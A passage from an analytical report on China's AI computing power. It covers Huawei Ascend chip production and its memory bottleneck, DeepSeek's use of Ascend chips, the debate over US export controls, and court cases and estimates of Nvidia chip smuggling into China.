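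MiniMax and Zhipu do not represent the whole industry well. They are start-ups, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large companies with far more money and their own data centres. Tencent's Japanese contract alone was worth eight times Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia. Epoch AI acknowledges that it lacks the data to compare overall compute budgets properly. Its author guessed, with little confidence, that the gap between Chinese and American developers had not changed much up to April 2026. The author thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years and might widen as American companies opened much larger data centres.

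The export controls cannot explain all of the difference in spending, because China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

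## Chinese-made chips: output and performance

Chinese-made chips provide about half of the compute inside China. Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, accounts for roughly four fifths of that domestic output, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI study of the company. Huawei's output is growing quickly, but the Ascends it makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips that Nvidia ships. The main reason at present is a shortage of memory, not of processors.

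### The production chain

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip in 2025, combines two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant mounts these parts side by side on a piece of silicon full of fine wiring. Every chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many chips Huawei can make.

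Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slow and expensive. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that ASML could still sell China older machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. The lack of EUV therefore limits the quality of Huawei's processors more than their number. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead until 2030.

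SMIC also has a lower yield, the share of dies that work: in July 2025 Epoch AI put it below 50 percent for 7-nanometre chips, against 90 percent at TSMC. Yield is lower for larger dies. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. A factory that gets a 70 percent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get 35 percent on a die of 400 square millimetres, 18 percent on one of about 665, the size of the 910C's dies, and 12 percent on one of 800. Huawei chose the 400-square-millimetre size for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, most likely to raise the yield, although this gave the 950 a lower peak speed than the 910C.

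Even so, SMIC can now make more processor dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. They expected it to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascend chips that year.

Packaging is not the main constraint either, since Chinese firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, but it may become a bigger problem. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the added speed would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a single failure in a large package ruins all the expensive parts inside.

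### Why memory became the bottleneck

Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. While SMIC was still struggling, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained through a Chinese intermediary, Sophgo. Export rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC says it followed the rules, and it stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. Each 910C uses two dies, so the stock was enough for about 1.4 million chips, and wafers no longer limited Huawei's output.

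The memory came mainly from Samsung, which Patel and colleagues say had failed to win orders from Western AI chipmakers. By their count, Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks, seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Because the Bureau gave exporters notice, China was able to buy more than half of its stockpile after the rule was public.

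Once that stockpile ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which was only beginning to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited memory, they calculated, China's processor dies would have sufficed for over five million. Beijing seems to have seen the problem in the same way. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services. (Negotiators also ask for what they think they can get, so this is only modest evidence.)

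Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. If that is right, the analysts were wrong to conclude earlier that output would fall.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
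| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The prediction about Chinese HBM was nearly right, but Huawei found a way to make half of its chips without any. The 950PR probably uses a memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in large quantities. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it is much better at processing prompts than at generating answers. A model can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so arithmetic speed matters most at that stage. It generates an answer one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each one, so memory speed matters most there.

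The estimates for smuggled memory are the least certain. Epoch AI derives them from unusually high revenues at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Epoch AI's total still matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Chris McGuire compared the total computing power of Huawei's chips with that of Nvidia's. He took chip speeds from the companies' published plans. In his middle case, he assumed Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and in his high case he doubled each number. He assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by 50% in each following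 year.

In McGuire's high case, Huawei's computing output was 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and fell to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his middle case, it started below 3 percent and fell to 1 percent. McGuire described his high case for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same number three months earlier, and Epoch AI later adopted it. The high case therefore looks like the better guide for 2025. Even 5 percent of Nvidia's output is very little, so his conclusion still holds.

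Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's share is at most 6 percent within the study's confidence intervals. For later years, Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone and found its output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that Huawei would get 75 percent of this HBM at first and 65 percent later.

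On these assumptions, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so its total output of computing power is almost 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM, but its new chips do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. More memory would help Huawei less and less, because its processors would increasingly be the weak point. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

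The 1 percent figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, so it doesn't cover everything China could make without foreign memory. In 2026 those chips provide about 380,000 H100e, roughly three times as much as the chips with Chinese HBM, and counting both brings Huawei to about 2 percent of Nvidia's output. The forecast also depends on SemiAnalysis's projections for CXMT, so it isn't independent of the earlier SemiAnalysis work. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, reaching 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 on Chinese HBM alone.

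Huawei's production in 2026 would be small compared with Nvidia's, but it would nearly double China's stock of Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's count for early 2026 put that stock at about 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Chinese companies can supply most of their home market while their output is far below Nvidia's. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. This is a share of what China buys, and China is buying few foreign chips, partly because Beijing itself limits imports. A complete ban on imports would raise the share to 100 percent even if Chinese companies made no more chips. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100e and accounts for four fifths of domestic production, all Chinese companies together make about 1.1 million. With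 imports of 120,000 H100e, they would have 90 percent of the home market, but their output would be only about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

### Running models on Ascend chips

The Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. The difference in memory bandwidth is smaller. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. That makes the 950DT a reasonable chip for running models for users.

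DeepSeek has now shown this in practice. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's figures from two hours of real traffic. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, the first token of the answer usually came within about 0.28 seconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user.

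These speeds are good, though the first makes the chip look faster than it is. DeepSeek had already processed most of the input and stored (cached) the result, so the Ascends did not have to process all 98,000 tokens in a quarter of a second. DeepSeek also chose the two hours and did not publish the same test on Nvidia chips.

The economics also look good. Each card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to DeepSeek figures in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. At that rate, a card in constant use would bring in its assumed price of $20,000 in about seven weeks, before electricity and other costs. However, the cards were 950DTs, the version that needs HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of those in 2026.

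### Training on Ascend chips

Training is harder for Huawei because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can delay the rest. Software matters as much as hardware, and Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has been used and corrected for many more years than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch AI found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. One exception was Spark 3.5, which the Chinese company iFlytek had reportedly trained entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024.

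Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's first attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed and that the company went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei had sent engineers to help train the model, called R2, but they never completed a training run. Patel and colleagues say that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Press accounts conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train that next model, V4, which it released in April 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports a narrower claim by Huawei that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz describes the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown.

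A senior American official gave a third account in February, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew. CFR also thinks DeepSeek probably used smuggled Blackwells. The official predicted that DeepSeek would hide the signs of American chips and publicly credit Huawei's, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. This prediction makes the accusation hard to test, because anyone who believes it can treat praise for Huawei as confirmation.

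DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains better clues. It explains how DeepSeek made its training calculations exactly repeatable, and much of the explanation is specific to Nvidia. For example, DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard library for multiplying matrices, and it gave each "SM", Nvidia's term for a block of arithmetic units, its own storage for part of the training calculation. The report mentions Ascends when it describes a method for moving data between chips while they compute. DeepSeek tested this method on both makes of chip but published only the Nvidia version.

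Even on a generous reading of Huawei's claim, most of V4's training ran on other chips. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. V4-Pro, the larger model, uses 49 billion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If Ascends had been used for all of Flash's run and none of Pro's, they would have done about a fifth of the total. DeepSeek most likely trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for part of Flash. The technical clues do not show which Nvidia chips it used, because they fit Blackwells and the H800s that China could buy legally until 2023 equally well.

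### The test on a thousand 910Cs

Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on trillions of tokens. In post-training, which is usually much shorter, they teach it to follow instructions or handle particular tasks. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. DeepSeek was not among the named participants. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, which takes more computing power than adjusting only a few.

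*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report by one of the institutions, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes what made this difficult. At first, the model's calculations used only 11.67 percent of the chips' peak speed. Communication between chips took up about half of the working time. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to split the model into more pieces, which had to exchange more data. The arithmetic units also sat mostly idle in the routines that work out which earlier parts of a text matter for each token, while data moved within the chip.

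The engineers changed how they divided the model, made the chips communicate and calculate at the same time, and merged small operations into larger ones. They also had an AI agent rewrite some of the slowest routines. Useful speed nearly tripled, to 34.22 percent of the peak. The post-training, on mathematical planning problems such as scheduling and transport, raised V4-Pro's average score from 70 to 77 percent.

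A 910C has a 16-bit peak of about 750 trillion operations a second. At 34 percent of that peak, it delivers about 260 trillion, or roughly 65 percent of what an H100 delivers in the worked example earlier. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found a similar figure for the 910C, 60 percent of H100 performance. At that speed, a thousand 910Cs would need about 14 months to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training, and ten thousand would need about six weeks. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has far more computing power than ten thousand 910Cs, so Huawei can supply enough chips for a run of this size. It is still unclear whether ten thousand or more Ascends can keep up this efficiency for weeks without breaking down, and a short post-training run on a thousand chips isn't enough to establish that.

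DeepSeek intends to try training on domestic chips again. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more of them was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026.

DeepSeek has also tried to influence how such chips are designed. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chipmakers not to keep making the links between chips faster than the arithmetic units need. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte a second of link speed can supply data for about 6 trillion operations a second. By that rule an Ascend 950 needs about 160 gigabytes a second, but Huawei plans about 1,000 for each chip in its next large system. The rule covers only one kind of communication, however, and the Shenzhen team lost most of its time to other kinds. Huawei credits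 "close technical collaboration" with DeepSeek for making V4 run on its whole Ascend range.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Many critics of the controls say the restrictions are helping to create the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. A Chinese developer that can buy H100s has little reason to struggle with CANN, but one that can't will use Ascends, report faults and adapt its models, making the chips easier for the next customer to use. DeepInfer fits this description, since any Chinese company can now copy solutions that DeepSeek worked out on Ascends. The commentators Chu interviewed see DeepInfer as a sign that Chinese companies can do without Nvidia, and TrendForce also thinks trade restrictions have sped up the building of a domestic supply chain.

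Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost none in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis. It is now building its own factories so that it depends less on SMIC.

But China wanted its own chips before the controls began. In a 2017 plan, its government named AI hardware as a weakness, so some of this investment would have come anyway. Supporters of the controls also point out that investment doesn't guarantee competitive chips. McGuire calculates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI accepts that customer feedback could improve Huawei's software quickly, but finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

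The two sides are partly talking about different controls. The ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while the restrictions on HBM, lithography machines and TSMC's services limit what Huawei can make for them. The self-reliance argument is much stronger against the chip ban than against the other restrictions. But the ban probably has little effect on Huawei's output for now, because Huawei is short of memory, not buyers. Extra customers mainly help it improve its software and pay for later growth.

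The restrictions on HBM may also encourage Chinese production in the long run, since they leave CXMT without legal foreign competition for the best memory. Epoch AI uses projections in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. In the meantime, China has less compute. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive in AI will therefore find the controls easier to defend than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

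## Court cases and investigations of chip smuggling

Smugglers have brought banned Nvidia chips into China, and a few people have admitted their part in court. The admitted quantities are small. The clearest figure, from a plea deal involving the company Hao Global, is 1,776 H100s, according to Epoch AI. American prosecutors allege quantities large enough to matter to a leading AI developer, but no court has found that such a developer used the chips. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

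### How chips leave lawful trade

Most AI chips reach customers inside servers, often eight to a machine, and server makers have to check that a buyer will not send the servers to China. Smugglers mostly get past this check by lying about who the buyer is. In the schemes that prosecutors and reporters describe, a company outside China orders servers for a data centre it claims to run. The server maker approves the order and ships it, often to South-East Asia, where many companies are building genuine data centres, so a large order looks normal. Brokers then send the machines on to China and find buyers for them.

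Selling the chips is the least risky step because it is not illegal inside China, so traders can advertise openly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Many sellers had only dozens of chips a month, though one described an order for 2,000.

The prices suggest that Chinese buyers badly wanted these chips. In three deals that Epoch AI collected from press reports, brokers charged about $50,000 per H100-class chip, roughly twice the manufacturer's price for an H100. One broker bought some 2,000 chips for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million. Part of the markup compensates brokers for the risk of getting caught, but few buyers would pay it if they could get enough good chips legally. The prices are fairly good evidence of a shortage in China as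 a whole, but weaker evidence of one among AI developers, since the customer in one of the three deals was an electrical appliance company.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme.

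Liaw and Chang arranged for a South-East Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to persuade Supermicro's compliance team that the servers were staying with Company-1.

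To pass an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of machines that were already in China. They reused some of the dummies for a later inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing these, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who counts machines and checks their serial numbers could therefore approve a warehouse with no working chips. This matters for other cases too, because companies accused of diversion often point to inspections they passed.

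According to the March charges, Company-1's purchases from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. News reports often give this total as the value of the servers the scheme diverted. Prosecutors expressly say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They probably believe the full amount was much larger, since the indictment also says that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the full amount was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

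Epoch AI calculates that $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, $510 million bought about 29,000, which is less than 2 percent of the compute in China. But if a single developer had all 29,000 and used them as efficiently as in the earlier worked example, it could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about ten days.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed* (2026). He has thus admitted to a conspiracy, but his plea does not prove the amounts or the guilt of the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that "three rogue individuals" subverted its compliance process.

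### A billion dollars of sales in about three months

In an investigation, the *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips had been smuggled into China between April and July 2025, when Washington was blocking sales of the H20. It described Nvidia's B200, a banned Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after and most widely available model. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the sales. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

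Some of these servers may be the same ones as in the Supermicro case. Supermicro's machines appeared repeatedly in the *Financial Times* investigation, especially in connection with Gate of the Era, although Dell and Asus products appeared as well. The prices are also consistent with an overlap. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice what the manufacturer charges, so the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China that spring could have sold there for as much as $1 billion. Adding the two figures could therefore count many chips twice.

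Prosecutors worked from the exporters' messages and records, while the journalists looked at sellers inside China, and both found large numbers of Blackwell chips arriving in the same few months. No court has tested the newspaper's total, but the two accounts together make it hard to believe that the trade was limited to small quantities carried in suitcases.

### Shao and Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a wider one, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). They added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the conspirators acted partly for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling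 scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

Prosecutors say Shao paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Supermicro stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw allegedly kept supplying it anyway, and asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary of the indictment and press coverage. At eight chips per server, that order would have included more than 8,000 chips.

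These are still allegations. Shao is a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with American export rules. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and nobody has accused it of taking part. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress a week before the indictment that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. He testified that any diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". He is hardly a neutral witness, because he has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who ran Megaspeed until 2025.

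The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned her and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue.

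### The missing 50,000 chips

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found machines equivalent to about 86,000 chips. If the other 50,000 or so went to China, they would have added the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's conversion. That figure exceeds the number of chips because most of them seem to have been Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

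Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. The count of 86,000 could also be too high if anyone prepared Megaspeed's sites the way prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants prepared theirs. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes, according to an account that Oreskovic links to.

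Reuters later obtained Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries, so actual purchases were smaller. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). They also support a lawful explanation for many of the purchases. Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and one of Megaspeed's largest customers, agreed to pay for computing power in data centres outside China.

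*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the largest entries, and the details make this explanation more plausible. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and a separate agreement with Apex covered 2,248 "computing modules". The matching number suggests that Megaspeed bought the servers to rent them to Alibaba. Two other entries for Apex cover 1,055 systems in total, at about $3.4 million each, which is roughly the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were those racks, the two deals involved some 76,000 chips, more than the whole gap that Bloomberg found. Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used the equipment.

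Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded an order for $804 million of Blackwell hardware in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The supplier was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to China's Inspur. If Aivres delivered, Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

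On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they would take part in diversion. Bot Mutiny points out in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) that the bureau did not say in the rule that they had already done so. Liang reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to "seek all legal avenues".

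Four days later, Bloomberg reported much more direct evidence that Blackwells had reached China. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a local bank with computer hardware as collateral. The loan filings gave the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and placed it in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Jensen Huang had said that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) adds that a second company had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a lender owned by a local government agency.

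Borrowers can lie about collateral, but inventing a serial number for a bank is risky. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the pledged rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte. Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The filings do not show how the rack got to Shanghai or that Megaspeed sent it. One rack provides very little compute, about 180 H100e. But the loan was worth more than four times what Megaspeed agreed to pay for such a rack, so Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment as well.

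### Did the chips reach leading developers?

Who ended up with the smuggled chips matters a great deal to the claim that a compute shortage holds back Chinese AI. If smuggled Blackwells went to DeepSeek, its models are weaker evidence of what a company can do under the export controls. If they went to appliance makers and speculators, the best developers may have been as short of chips as the controls were meant to leave them.

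The most specific accusation concerns DeepSeek. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. By this account, intermediaries installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal. After inspectors approved the sites, the intermediaries took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", but that it would follow up any tip.

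The American official who accused DeepSeek two months later thought the Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia. The location matters because DeepSeek could lawfully have rented such chips abroad, but chips in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly have arrived illegally. The official's evidence is secret, and The Information's sources were anonymous. Both reports may be based on the same intelligence, in which case the second adds little. Prosecutors have not charged DeepSeek, and none of the accounts of the Supermicro indictments name it as a customer.

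Nvidia's reply is less convincing now. The Supermicro charges describe a deception about as elaborate as a phantom data centre, and the Shanghai filings record a complete Blackwell rack in China. Both make the DeepSeek story more plausible, but neither is evidence that DeepSeek was the buyer.

Smuggling could also have supplied enough chips. If a B200 does 2.5 times the useful work of an H100, 2,000 B200s could complete V4-Pro's main training run in about eight weeks. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025 had the computing power of more than 11,000 B200s, so DeepSeek would have needed less than a fifth of that batch. The public evidence makes it plausible, and perhaps more likely than not, that DeepSeek trained on smuggled chips, but doesn't prove it.

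Even less is known about other leading developers. The accusation against Moonshot concerns chips in Thailand, and Alibaba's recorded dealings with Megaspeed were for computing power outside China. Developers may also have used smuggled chips without buying any. The companies in the Shanghai filings pledged their hardware as collateral for loans, as a business that rents out computing power might, and their customers could have included a developer. Investigators who trace chips to a data centre operator learn little about whose models run there.

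### Buyers with military links

Prosecutors make more definite claims about links to the Chinese military. They say one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in charge of the case, said the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, "including those with ties to the Chinese military", according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr reports that one alleged customer was a conglomerate with such ties, but does not name it.

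The word "ties" is vague, since many large Chinese companies do some business with the armed forces. A conglomerate might use its servers for weapons design, a chatbot or both. Prosecutors have not publicly explained what these customers did with the chips. Liaw's trial may reveal the companies' identities.

If the allegation is true, the controls failed seriously, since their stated purpose includes keeping advanced chips out of weapons design and military planning. But chips that went to a missile supplier did not go to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the leading AI developers could still face a real shortage even if the total number of smuggled chips is large.

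### Schemes that nobody has detected

Court cases and press investigations only reveal smuggling that somebody noticed. The number of cases also depends on how hard the authorities look, so 17 defendants under one administration could mean more smuggling, better enforcement or both. Some cases may involve only attempted smuggling. In a separate prosecution from March 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* says that three people "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand.

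The known cases are probably also larger than is typical, because large orders attract attention. The appliance company's order, for about 2,400 chips, was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. A trader who moves a few dozen chips at a time is less likely to be noticed. In Epoch AI's list of twelve diversion cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of the computing power. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 H100e to 171,000.

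Cases also become public long after the smuggling takes place. Prosecutors filed their first charges in the Supermicro case ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, and named Shao nine months after that. Chips smuggled in 2026, after Blackwells had become common, may not appear in court papers until 2027 or later.

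## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Smugglers probably brought several hundred thousand H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. The most detailed estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. Its 90 percent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how many smuggled chips journalists and prosecutors have missed.

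If 660,000 smuggled H100e is a third of China's total, China got about 1.3 million from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling would then account for 18 percent of China's compute at the low end of the interval (290,000 H100e) and 55 percent at the high end (1.6 million).

### From alleged cases to a total

Every smuggled chip is diverted from legal trade outside China and then sold inside China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of the total, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence about the resale market, and combined them.

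The diversion estimate starts from twelve alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed. It adjusted the figure downwards because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case reached China, and that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips in the Megaspeed case did. It also reduced the count across all the cases by about 20 percent to allow for errors in reporting.

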